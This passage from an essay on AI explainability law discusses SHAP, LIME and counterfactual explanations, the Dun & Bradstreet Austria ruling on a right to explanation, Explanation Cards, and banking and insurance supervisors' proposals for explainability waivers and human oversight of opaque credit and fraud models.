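2. Run each copy through the black box and record the prediction.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results and report its coefficients.

The example has only four possible files. If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives 0.20 for low income and 0.25 for high debt, the same as the Shapley shares. If instead a file with one change counts half as much as the applicant's own, and the file with two changes counts a quarter as much, the coefficients become 0.23 and 0.28, although the bank's model is the same. The explanation therefore depends on how quickly somebody decides the weights should fall. LIME normally also draws the altered copies at random, so two runs for the same applicant can give different results.

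### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation comes from a search. The program looks for the file most similar to the applicant's that the model would accept:

minimise distance(applicant, changed file), subject to risk(changed file) ≤ limit

Suppose the bank lends at predicted risks up to 0.30. If the woman in the example had an ordinary amount of debt, her risk would be 0.30 and she would get the loan. If she had an ordinary income but the same debt as now, her risk would be 0.35 and the bank would still refuse. So the bank can tell her that she would have received the loan if her debt had been at the ordinary level. She can act on that, and she could not have worked it out from the shares of 0.20 and 0.25.

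With a limit of 0.35, either change would be enough, and the bank would have to choose which to mention. With a limit of 0.25, she would need both. Whoever sets up the search must also decide how to measure distance, including how a thousand dollars less debt compares with a thousand dollars more income, and which changes to rule out, such as becoming younger. One widely used program, DiCE, returns several different counterfactuals so the applicant can pick the one that suits her. Sovrano and colleagues note that DiCE's results can differ from run to run because the search starts from a random point.

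Sandra Wachter and her colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017. A bank can check one by making the stated changes to an applicant's file and running it through the model again. It is harder to tell how faithfully the other two methods reflect what a model does, or whether any of the three leads to better decisions.

### Whether the AI Act requires these methods

In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) read the draft AI Act as neither requiring providers to use explanation methods nor banning black-box models. They disagreed with commentators who expected the Act to force companies to give up black-box models, and with others who expected explanation methods to become the way to comply. Their example was software that monitors students during exams. According to Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation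 to Interaction*, Panigutti and colleagues used it to show how a provider could arrange transparency and human oversight even if the software's decisions were not inherently interpretable.

Their reasoning was partly about the explanation methods. Nannini reports that they found explanations unstable, saw no standard way to evaluate them, and worried that explanations might make overseers rely on the system even more. So their paper does not support the idea that a provider complies by attaching SHAP values to every output.

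Their reading still fits the final text, since neither Article 13 nor Article 14 names a method. Günther and colleagues, writing in October 2026 about the amended Act, still quote the requirement of sufficient transparency. The wording on interpretation tools became slightly looser. Under the Commission's proposal, providers had to take into account "in particular the characteristics of the system" and the tools available, whereas the final version mentions the tools only as an example.

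In other respects the final Act goes further than the proposal. Article 86 contains the right to an explanation, and Article 13 now lists information relevant to explaining the output, where applicable. The Act therefore leaves the method open but specifies more about what people should be able to learn.

In a narrower disagreement about the draft, Maxwell and Dumas argued in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) that its explicit requirements concerned global explanations. But they thought providers would probably find that overseers needed local ones too, because an overseer has to evaluate individual results. This is compatible with Panigutti and colleagues' reading, since the law can let providers choose any method and a provider may still find no way to prepare a loan officer for a particular refusal without explaining it. A points score is its own explanation,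 but explaining a network's refusal will require something like the three methods above.

How much Article 86 adds is also disputed. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, part of an EU training course, describes it as narrower than the equivalent GDPR right because it leaves out the logic behind the decision. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) calls the article's scope controversial and says that the article, which addresses deployers, may indirectly create obligations for providers.

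### A refused phone contract

The clearest legal support for usable explanations comes from the GDPR. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract that would have cost €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

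The company had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, although it had supplied nothing further. CK then sued to have the ruling enforced. The Vienna court that heard this case noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, yet the company had assessed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

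That court appointed an expert, who said that CK should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to disclose a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that people have a genuine right to an explanation of both how the automated mechanism works and its result in their case. At least for decisions covered by the GDPR's rules on automated decision-making, this largely settles the old dispute in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi saw only a right to general information. The Court reasoned that the right is meant to let people express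 their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

The Court used this purpose to decide what counts as meaningful information. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people should be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

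The company must also explain why its real assessment differed from the one it sent CK. The complexity of the operations does not release it from the duty to explain, so a bank cannot refuse an explanation because its black-box model is too complicated. The Court did not say what happens if a company tries to explain and fails.

The Court held that a company that believes the required information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because it decides the outcome before anyone has weighed the interests in the case.

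The judgment covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having a loan officer sign each refusal. An earlier ruling makes that difficult. As Nannini recounts, the Court held in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is already an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it. If the officer really decides for herself, the case may still fall outside these rules. The applicant would then have to rely on Article 86, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

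In the loan example, the bank could write: "We used your income and your debt. With ordinary debt you would have received the loan, but an ordinary income alone would not have been enough." This is probably close to what the Court had in mind. But the ruling does not directly address what an overseer must know, because CK was an affected person and the GDPR right belongs to her. An explanation that lets an applicant contest one decision may not help a loan officer notice that the model is failing for a whole group of applicants.

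### Matching the methods to the duties

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods suit which parts of the Act. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, decided which properties each provision requires, and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. These are their ratings for the three methods described above, with the scores that follow from their formula:

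| | SHAP | LIME | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only inputs that mattered | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Misses no input that mattered | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Covers the model's full reasoning | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Similar cases get similar explanations | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard to manipulate | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Short | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Level of detail | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Score for Article 86 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Score for Articles 13 and 14 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

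The differences between the duties fit the idea of usability. On their reading, an explanation for an affected person under Article 86 must be short and concern that person's own case, but it need not be complete. Information for deployers and overseers under Articles 13 and 14 can be longer, and must be reasonably complete and cover both single cases and the whole system. They suggest that providers use SHAP for the technical file and show users simpler rules or decision trees.

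The ratings are the weak point. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for initial estimates, then revised every one after reviewing the literature. They warn that the scores only compare these ten methods and do not prove compliance. They also found that modest changes to the legal weights did not alter the ranking, but that check does not test the ratings.

Sovrano and colleagues' rating of 4 for SHAP's stability is questionable. They define stability as giving similar explanations for similar inputs, but they justify the rating by noting that SHAP's results are usually stable "for a fixed model and input", which is a weaker property. Günther and colleagues show a case in which patients of nearly the same age get SHAP values for age with opposite signs. SHAP's top rating for naming the right inputs applies only to exact Shapley values, and Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that approximations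 can be less faithful.

So the assessment helps a provider rule out poor choices, such as relying on LIME alone, but a score of 0.84 does not mean that SHAP fulfils 84% of the duty.

### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues accept that most readers will misunderstand a SHAP value or counterfactual presented on its own. To prevent this, they propose that every explanation come with an Explanation Card, on which the provider states in plain language what the reader may and may not conclude from the explanation.

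Their sample card for a refused loan uses old German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks. It tells the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. It says the advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as she does not open a checking account, and that her housing and other loans make no difference. The advice may fail if her job or number of dependants changes. The last paragraph says that similar applicants under 26.5 years old get the same refusal and advice.

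To write such a card, the provider has to test the model around the counterfactual. Günther and colleagues use three conditions:

- Monotonicity: going further in the recommended direction does not bring the refusal back.
- Stability of the counterfactual: the advice still works if other details change somewhat, for example because the applicant is two years older by then.
- Stability around the input: the same change works for similar applicants.

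They prove that a counterfactual that meets neither of the two stability conditions is uninformative about the model in a precise mathematical sense. For example, an applicant who knows only that she would get the loan with exactly $14,000 saved at age 32 has no reason to expect approval at 34. If saving more could make the model reject her again, as with the network in the first section, a bank using a card would have to tell her so, and would probably want to fix the model first.

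Their second card is for a doctor whose system predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. A graph of such values for other patients rises with age, so the doctor may conclude that the predicted risk would be higher if this patient were older. But in one of their examples, a higher age lowers the prediction because it also changes the shares of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise. The card therefore adds a band, calculated from the 50 most similar patients, that shows how much the prediction can move when age changes. If the band is wide, the doctor knows not to draw that conclusion from the graph.

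A card would address the ambiguity in the worked example, where two models produced the same shares, by showing the loan officer how far the risk moves when only the debt changes. Günther and colleagues suggest that providers supply cards as part of the information Article 13 requires, and that deployers use them to write explanations under Article 86.

The proposal has two gaps. First, nobody has yet tested whether applicants or doctors understand the cards, and Günther and colleagues leave that test to future work. Second, the model behind the sample loan card is a decision tree, so the provider can read off exactly where the advice stops working. With a network of thirty inputs, the provider would have to search for those limits and might miss some. The cards seem most useful where a complex model behaves simply around the case in question.

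### What practitioners find difficult

Dhaini and colleagues asked eight European experts what stands in the way of compliance. They held the interviews between December 2024 and March 2025 with people in law, consulting, AI research and related work, nearly all of them in the private sector. Three obstacles came up repeatedly:

- The Act does not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable.
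- Explaining a model seems to cost accuracy.
- Few organisations have staff who can use the explanation tools properly.

One interviewee said that tools like SHAP were "too technical for most end-users". Several feared that vague rules would lead companies to give superficial explanations just to comply. The experts wanted rules for each sector, explanations designed around their users, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out ways of complying under supervision. Some also favoured combining accurate models with simpler ones that explain them.

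Guidance and training could largely remove the first and third obstacles. For post-hoc methods, the second is partly a misunderstanding, because adding SHAP to a finished model doesn't change its predictions. Accuracy suffers only if the company replaces or simplifies the model, and the benchmarks in the previous section suggest that the loss is often small for tabular data. On the whole, the interviews support the claim that the duty is feasible but underspecified, although they are thin evidence. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 50 people to get eight interviews, and they collected opinions without testing whether anyone's explanations worked.

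### Who chooses the explanation

The most serious objection to this view is that a "usable" explanation may be whichever one suits the provider. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) raises this problem for cases where the party giving the explanation has an interest in what it shows. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on Explanation Cards.

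In the worked example, the bank could easily hide that it penalises low incomes. It could choose a reference applicant who also has a low income and a risk of 0.30. Only debt would then differ, so the explanation would attribute the whole 0.35 difference in risk to debt and none to income. The arithmetic would be correct, but the applicant would never learn that her income counted against her. If the bank lends at risks up to 0.35, it could hide the penalty in a counterfactual too by mentioning only her debt, although an ordinary income would also have been enough to get her the loan.

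Gyevnar and colleagues report a related warning from the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale. A right to "some" explanation could make poor automated decisions acceptable, because the company can point to the explanation even if nobody can use it to challenge the result.

An explanation is usable only if it serves the reader's purpose. The Court tied the explanation to the person's ability to contest the decision and read the GDPR as covering "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles. A bank that hides the effect of income leaves out something relevant and removes a possible ground for complaint. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation to CK would fail for the simpler reason that it did not match the company's actual assessment.

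A technical standard could also leave the provider fewer choices by requiring it to fix the method, the reference group and the measure of distance before it sees any particular case, and to use the same ones for everybody. The standard could require the provider to give all short counterfactuals instead of one. An authority that suspected manipulation could then run the model with other reference applicants and compare the results. It would need access to the network, but would not have to understand it. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* notes that market surveillance authorities can in certain cases obtain documentation, data and even source code.

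These measures would catch many flattering explanations, but the standards for them do not exist yet, and the applicant cannot run such checks herself. A company can also use the requirement to be concise as an excuse for leaving things out. The loan officer has even less protection, because her employer bought the system and may not want her to reverse many of its decisions, and because the Court's demanding test of relevance was about applicants.

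A provider may test its network carefully and disclose on the card that no stable counterfactual exists for this applicant, or that the graph of SHAP values does not reflect how the prediction changes. The loan officer then knows not to trust the explanation, but she still has no usable reason for the refusal. If the duty requires a usable explanation, the bank has not met it in that case, and the Act does not make clear whether the bank may keep using the model.

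## The case for waivers and graded duties

Suppose the bank tests its network and finds that it cannot give a reliable reason for refusing some applicants. It might still want to keep the network because it predicts defaults better than any model people can understand. The most detailed proposals for allowing this, through explainability waivers or duties graded by risk, come from banking and insurance supervision. They rest on the idea that good evidence that something works can partly replace an account of how it works. The best-known defence of that idea comes from medicine.

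### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it helps. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that medicine should not reject an accurate black-box model merely because nobody can explain it. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers know enough about loads and materials to calculate whether a bridge will stand and to justify each decision. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease, so they often have better evidence that a treatment works than for any theory of how it works.

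London adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because these participants had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

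London would therefore treat models much as regulators treat drugs, which they approve for particular conditions. He would limit each model to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate. Developers would look for the circumstances in which the model fails and compare it with current practice in trials on new patients. Hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards. He calls a general preference for simpler medical models a "lethal prejudice", because lower accuracy means missed diagnoses.

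Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly argued in 2021 that doctors cannot use current explanation methods to decide whether to trust a particular output, and that thoroughly validating models on both the developers' own data and outside data is a more direct way to make them safe. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the *Hastings Center Report*, replies to critics of such methods that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a black box, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. A hospital can both validate a model and explain it, but the dispute matters when the most accurate model is one that nobody can explain well.

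London tests his view on a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as safer than others, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. The researchers, led by Rich Caruana, preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about who dies under normal care, which was the question its data could answer. It would have been a mistake to use it for a different question, such as who needs intensive care.

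This is a good reply, but it depends on somebody noticing that the question has changed. If a hospital had planned to use the network to allocate intensive care, a test on past records would not have exposed the problem, because asthmatic patients in those records did die less often. A trial on new patients would have, but perhaps after some had gone without the care they needed. Someone reading an interpretable model could have spotted the problem beforehand.

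The comparison with medicines is also weaker outside medicine. A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't count the applicants it was wrong to refuse. Employers have the same problem with the candidates they reject. A patient usually wants the most accurate diagnosis available, but a model's high average accuracy doesn't help a refused applicant show that the bank is wrong about her.

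### Whether people face a lower standard

A loan officer cannot describe what happened in her brain when she refused an application, and she isn't required to. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that regulators hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Supporters of this argument often cite an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

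Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* splits the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if so, people are mistaken to worry that AI should be more transparent. Hill attacks the second premise, which is certainly open to doubt. If loan officers and neural networks are equally opaque, a bank may have reason to demand more transparency from both.

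Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the claim that people and AI systems are equally opaque. When a loan officer says that she refused someone because of unsteady income, she tends to commit herself to that reason and is then more likely to treat unsteady income the same way next time, which makes her easier to predict. So even if the reason was partly invented, stating it can help make it true. A LIME explanation has no such effect on the network it describes. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent for this reason, and accepts that automated decisions might still be better overall.

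Others accept that the standards differ and think they should. The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (this Günther did not work on Explanation Cards) argue that some situations demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. When a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail, for example, an explanation in terms of its apparent reasons will not reveal the fault, and somebody has to look at the design. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) offers three further reasons for testing algorithms more strictly:

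- An algorithm makes the same decision in thousands of cases, which leaves a pattern that people can check.
- A lawyer can cross-examine a human decision maker but not an algorithm.
- A score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 allows exact tests of what would have changed the result, which human judgments rarely do.

The point about scale seems the most important for a bank. A loan officer prejudiced against the self-employed affects only the people she sees, while a network with the same fault affects every applicant at every branch. But all three points are reasons for testing, and *Beyond Explanation* emphasises that testing does not require the company to disclose the model. They fit quite well with a waiver that allows an opaque model in exchange for more tests.

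One can also defend transparency without treating people and machines differently. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that opaque decisions threaten people's autonomy whether a person or a machine makes them. It notes that hiring committees explain their decisions in coarse terms, such as a candidate's lack of relevant experience, and never by describing their members' neurons.

Even if accepted, the double-standard argument gives the bank little support for a waiver. Zerilli and colleagues still want automated decisions to come with explanations like the ones people give each other, and object only to demands for the machine's inner workings. Their argument therefore supports the usable explanations described in the previous section, but a bank needs a waiver when even those are inadequate.

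Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, would replace the goal of transparency with that of understanding why a decision is correct. Even a fully transparent points score does not justify the penalties it assigns. On this view, though, a bank that uses a black-box network cannot rely on test results alone, because they show how often the network is right but not why it is right about a particular applicant.

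### How a waiver for banks would work

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a waiver in more detail than any other work discussed here. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published the paper, which is not binding and does not represent the Bank's official policy.

The paper starts from the guidelines that financial supervisors already have for models of any kind, and reviews those from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Few mention explainability, but many imply it. Under US guidance, for example, the business units that use a model should be able to question its assumptions when its outputs make no sense. The Emirati standards treat a model from an outside supplier as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. Many banks would struggle to meet that rule. In a 2024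 British survey, half of the responding financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers.

These guidelines call for closer scrutiny of riskier models and count complexity as a risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that, ironically, explainability then matters most for the models that lack it. If supervisors applied the rules strictly, banks could not use such models for anything important.

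To avoid this, the paper treats explainability as a matter of degree. For critical activities, banks would normally have to use interpretable models, or black boxes with sufficiently informative explanation methods, probably several at once. They would set an explainability standard for each use, based on how critical the use is and how complex the model is. Standards would be highest where the bank will probably have to explain decisions to customers or regulators, or where a wrong output could be costly. A chatbot that only staff use would need much less explanation than a credit model.

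Developers would also have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. They could do this by building simpler "challenger" models and showing how much better the complex model performs in scenarios with substantially different inputs. This goes a little further than Rudin's weaker rule, under which companies would only have to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task.

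The waiver is for a complex model that still falls short of the bank's explainability standard. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow it on three conditions:

- Its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler, more traditional models.
- The gap between its explainability and the standard is limited.
- The decision takes account of how risky the use is.

The bank would also need safeguards:

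- Frequent tests, some of them by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results.
- Continuous monitoring of whether its outputs remain consistent as conditions change.
- Stronger risk management, data governance and human oversight to make up for the missing explanations.
- Circuit breakers, which halt the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations.
- For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, readiness to stop using the model as soon as relevant flaws appear.

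The performance condition brings this proposal close to Rudin's stricter rule, since both would allow a black box that performs clearly better. The two sides differ mainly in how often they expect to find such a model and how much they trust the explanations that come with it.

The condition that the gap be limited is much vaguer. *Explainability of an AI system*, a comment by the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, calls the notion "subject to caution". To measure the gap, a supervisor would have to measure how well the bank can explain the model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves write that there are no universally accepted measures of whether an explanation is correct or complete. The bank also sets the standard, so it could avoid needing a waiver by setting a low one. Supervisors would therefore have to review the standards as well as the models.

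Taken seriously, this condition would exclude most large language models from important decisions, because their explainability gap is large. The paper seems to accept this, since it predicts that the lack of explainability will confine language models to low-risk activities in some cases, partly because banks do not know how the suppliers trained them.

### The conditions applied to an invented fraud model

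An invented example shows how much the conditions leave to judgment. A bank compares two models for detecting fraudulent card payments, using past payments that include 100 frauds. It adjusts both models so that each wrongly flags 300 honest payments. The simple model catches 70 of the frauds and the complex one catches 85. (The AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes fraud detection, so the example tests the waiver and not the Act.)

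The complex model halves missed frauds, from 30 to 15, without troubling additional honest customers. To check whether this is luck, the bank looks at the frauds on which the models disagree. Suppose that only the complex model caught 20 of these and only the simple one caught 5. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in a thousand, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

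The comparison may still be unfair. If the simple model is a linear score, and an Explainable Boosting Machine, which is also readable, would have caught 83 frauds, the complex model's advantage over readable models is 2 frauds, not 15. Fraudsters also change their methods. If the bank tries both models on 100 frauds from a new scam, and the simple one catches 60 and the complex one 55, the complex model is no longer clearly better. The bank could reasonably choose either, depending on how common it expects such scams to become.

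Suppose the bank's explainability standard covers the reason the fraud analyst sees with each alert, such as an unusually large amount. When the bank replaces the amount with an ordinary one and reruns the model, the alert should disappear. The standard requires this for 95% of alerts, and the complex model passes this test for 88%. The proposal doesn't establish whether this gap of seven percentage points in explainability counts as limited. The gap would be harder to accept if the failures were concentrated among payments to one country than if they were spread evenly, because customers with family there would bear most of the burden.

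The risk depends on what the bank does with an alert. If it holds the payment for ten minutes while the analyst phones the customer, a false alarm is a nuisance. If it closes the account, an honest customer may be unable to pay the rent. A supervisor could sensibly waive the duty to explain for the holds but not for the closures, even though both rely on the same model.

The safeguards are easy to apply here. The bank soon learns the truth about most payments, because customers report the frauds it missed and the analyst can ask them about the payments it flagged. This lets the bank recalculate both error rates every week. It can also have an outside firm check that identical payments get identical scores, and it can keep the simple model running and switch to it automatically if alerts triple within an hour.

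A waiver is much harder to justify for the refused loan. On tables of data like the bank's, readable models are usually almost as accurate as ordinary black boxes, so the bank may not be able to show that its network is significantly better. The bank also gets no feedback on whether the people it refuses would have repaid. And a waiver from a banking supervisor could not remove the applicant's right to an explanation, which the Dun & Bradstreet ruling upholds for automated decisions however complex the model. In Europe, then, a waiver of this kind could at most relax the bank's duties to its supervisor and its own staff.

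### Models that set a bank's capital

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues deal separately with models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. Banks have an interest in low risk estimates, which let them hold less capital, but depositors and taxpayers may bear some of the loss if the estimates are wrong. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, wrote in 2001 that a black box that bank staff do not understand well gives no confidence in the bank's estimates. Dutch supervisors have noted that AI models may fail the requirement that results be "plausible and intuitive" even when their unintuitive results are better estimates.

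Supervisors could forbid complex models for this purpose, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that banks would then have little reason to develop good ones for managing risk either. As a compromise, they propose allowing complex models only for certain types of risk and exposure, or subjecting them to a stricter output floor, which is a lower limit on the results a bank's own models can produce.

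Once Basel III, the current international agreement, fully applies, the floor will be 72.5% of the capital the standard formulas require. If those formulas require €100 million and the bank's own models require €60 million, the bank will have to hold €72.5 million. If supervisors set a hypothetical floor of 85% for black-box models, it would have to hold €85 million.

A floor leaves the model as opaque as before but limits how much damage it can do. The bank could apply the same idea to loans by letting the network approve applicants but never refuse them. The bank would reassess everyone else with a readable score. The network's wrong approvals would cost the bank money, and no applicant would receive a refusal that nobody could explain. The bank would lose part of the network's advantage, though, because the readable score would decide the most difficult cases.

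### What insurance supervisors recommend

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which has members from more than 200 jurisdictions, completed its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) two months before the banking paper appeared. The IAIS paper applies existing principles to AI and proposes no new standards for now, according to Asia Insurance Review's *IAIS releases final version of its application paper* (2025). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise its recommendations on explainability.

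Supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where these matter to consumers or to the insurer's solvency. An insurer could use only simple models, or use complex ones just to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. It could also use complex models only with explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME. If the risks are high or these tools are inadequate, it could consider a simpler model. If a highly complex model cannot be explained as well as desired, the insurer should consider other measures, such as better data management and human oversight, and document them.

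That last recommendation works much like a waiver, but it lacks the banking paper's condition on performance. An insurer could adopt an opaque model that was no better than a simple one, as long as it documented how it compensated for the opacity. The IAIS also mentions simpler models as an alternative whenever risks are high, even if the complex model is more accurate. It leaves the choice between these options to insurers and national supervisors, so two supervisors could follow the same guidance and treat the same model differently.

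The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, takes a similar position in its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025), which is addressed to national supervisors and sets out a risk-based, proportionate approach. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *EU insurance supervisor guides firms on managing AI risks*, insurers should be able to explain outcomes meaningfully, and should use stronger guardrails and more human oversight where complexity prevents a full explanation.

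EIOPA's opinion does not cover AI systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, as Funds Europe reported, and it adds no new legal requirements. The Act classes the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals as high-risk, but not car insurance. So an insurer can follow the opinion and compensate for an opaque car insurance model with more oversight. If it uses the same kind of model to price health insurance for individuals, it has to satisfy the AI Act, which does not specify whether more oversight can make up for opacity.

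### Documentation by default

Daniel Schnurr, who holds a chair in machine learning at the University of Regensburg, thinks a much lighter duty will usually satisfy the AI Act. In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), he argues that deployers can generally interpret a system's output if the provider tells them what the system can do, how well it performs and where its limits are. The provider could put this on a model card, a standard fact sheet about a model, and add the known risks and how the rest of the system processes the model's output. An interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation would be necessary only where an analysis of a particular risk domain had shown the need for one. The analysis would have to consider whether the methods are feasible in that domain, how they affect accuracy and other goals, and whether they reduce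 the risk.

The banking paper would require a bank to earn permission to use a model it cannot explain well. Schnurr's proposal would instead require explanations only after someone has shown that they are worth requiring. In areas where nobody has done that analysis yet, the provider would need only the documentation.

Schnurr combines this with a minimum level of accuracy. A system should do at least as well as the average person at the same task, or as well as a conventional technical system if one is in common use and does better than people. Established AI systems also count in the comparison. A provider whose system falls below the minimum would have to prove that the system's benefits outweigh the risks of its lower accuracy. In the loan example, the bank's system would probably have to match an ordinary scorecard. A black box that only matched the scorecard could replace it, but would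 not get a waiver under the banking paper's proposal, which requires it to be significantly better.

Article 13 of the Act gives Schnurr's proposal some support, since it requires information relevant to explaining an output only "where applicable". But it lists that information separately from accuracy figures, which suggests that the legislators did not think those figures would always be enough. A loan officer also cannot tell from the error rate for all applicants whether a particular refusal is an error. The proposal is more convincing for a system whose outputs the user can easily check another way.

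CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, lists Amazon, Microsoft, Booking.com, Mozilla, and Belgian and Greek regulators among the members that supported the project or gave input. These members are not responsible for what Schnurr wrote, but companies that sell AI systems would benefit from having to provide only documentation by default.

This summer's amendments could have settled who needs to show what, but in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises them for moving the Act's dates while leaving its design largely unchanged. She acknowledges some improvements, including a ban on AI systems designed to produce intimate images of people without their consent. Her main examples of unsolved problems are unfinished standards, a shortage of organisations qualified to assess products under several EU laws, and unclear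 supervision of regulatory sandboxes.

Raposo argues that standards meant to cover health care, policing and education alike will be close to meaningless in some of them. She does not discuss explainability, but her criticism applies to it and is a good reason to set explainability requirements for each domain, as Schnurr suggests. It is also unclear whether the Act lets a provider weigh accuracy against opacity. Article 9 requires providers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level but does not specify whether a system's benefits count in deciding what is acceptable.

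She also warns that complicated rules favour companies with enough money and lawyers to deal with them. Waivers could have this effect too. A large bank can afford challenger models, outside testers and continuous monitoring, while a small lender would pay nearly as much for them and spread the cost over far fewer loans. Small lenders might end up using readable models because they could not afford to prove they deserved a waiver.

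### Human oversight as compensation for opacity

The banking paper, the IAIS and EIOPA all count human oversight among the measures that can make up for missing explanations. This looks circular. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a warning from the Swiss financial supervisor FINMA that people cannot critically assess results they are unable to understand, explain or reproduce. If a loan officer cannot tell why the network refused an applicant, more time or a second officer will not help her find out. The IAIS also recommends that systems that cannot provide enough confidence under unexpected conditions fail safely or hand over to a person. A handover would make the problem worse, because the person would get the most unusual cases with the least help.

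The criticism holds when oversight consists of judging the model's reasons, but an overseer can sometimes check an output without knowing them. A fraud analyst, for example, can phone the customer and ask whether he made the payment. She does not need to know why the model flagged it, and his answer is better evidence than a SHAP value would be.

A loan officer has no such test. She can assess the application herself, but if the bank bought the network because it predicts defaults better than its officers do, she will often be wrong when she overrules it. Even if she knows the applicant has savings at another bank, she cannot tell how much they should matter unless she can add them to the input and run the network again.

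Before granting a waiver, a supervisor should ask what the overseer will check the system's output against. If the overseer will use other evidence, such as a phone call or a second medical test, human oversight can compensate for a poor explanation. If the overseer will have only the explanation that fell short of the standard, the supervisor should give oversight of individual cases no weight and decide whether the other safeguards are enough.

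Those safeguards can work without anyone understanding the model's reasons. If false alarms in the fraud example rise from 300 to 900, a statistician can stop the model without knowing the cause. But such statistics reveal a fault only when it affects many cases. One wrong refusal in an otherwise accurate month will not show up in them, and the applicant may be the only person with a reason to look for it.

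## The case for relying on institutions instead of individual overseers

The proposals so far rely on the loan officer to oversee the system and differ over what she needs to know. Some scholars doubt that any explanation would enable her to do so. She may have only a few minutes for each application, her employer chose the software, and she almost never finds out whether a refusal was right. These scholars would give the main responsibility to institutions: the agency or company that adopts a system, the auditors and authorities that inspect it, and the courts.

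### What is wrong with requiring a human overseer

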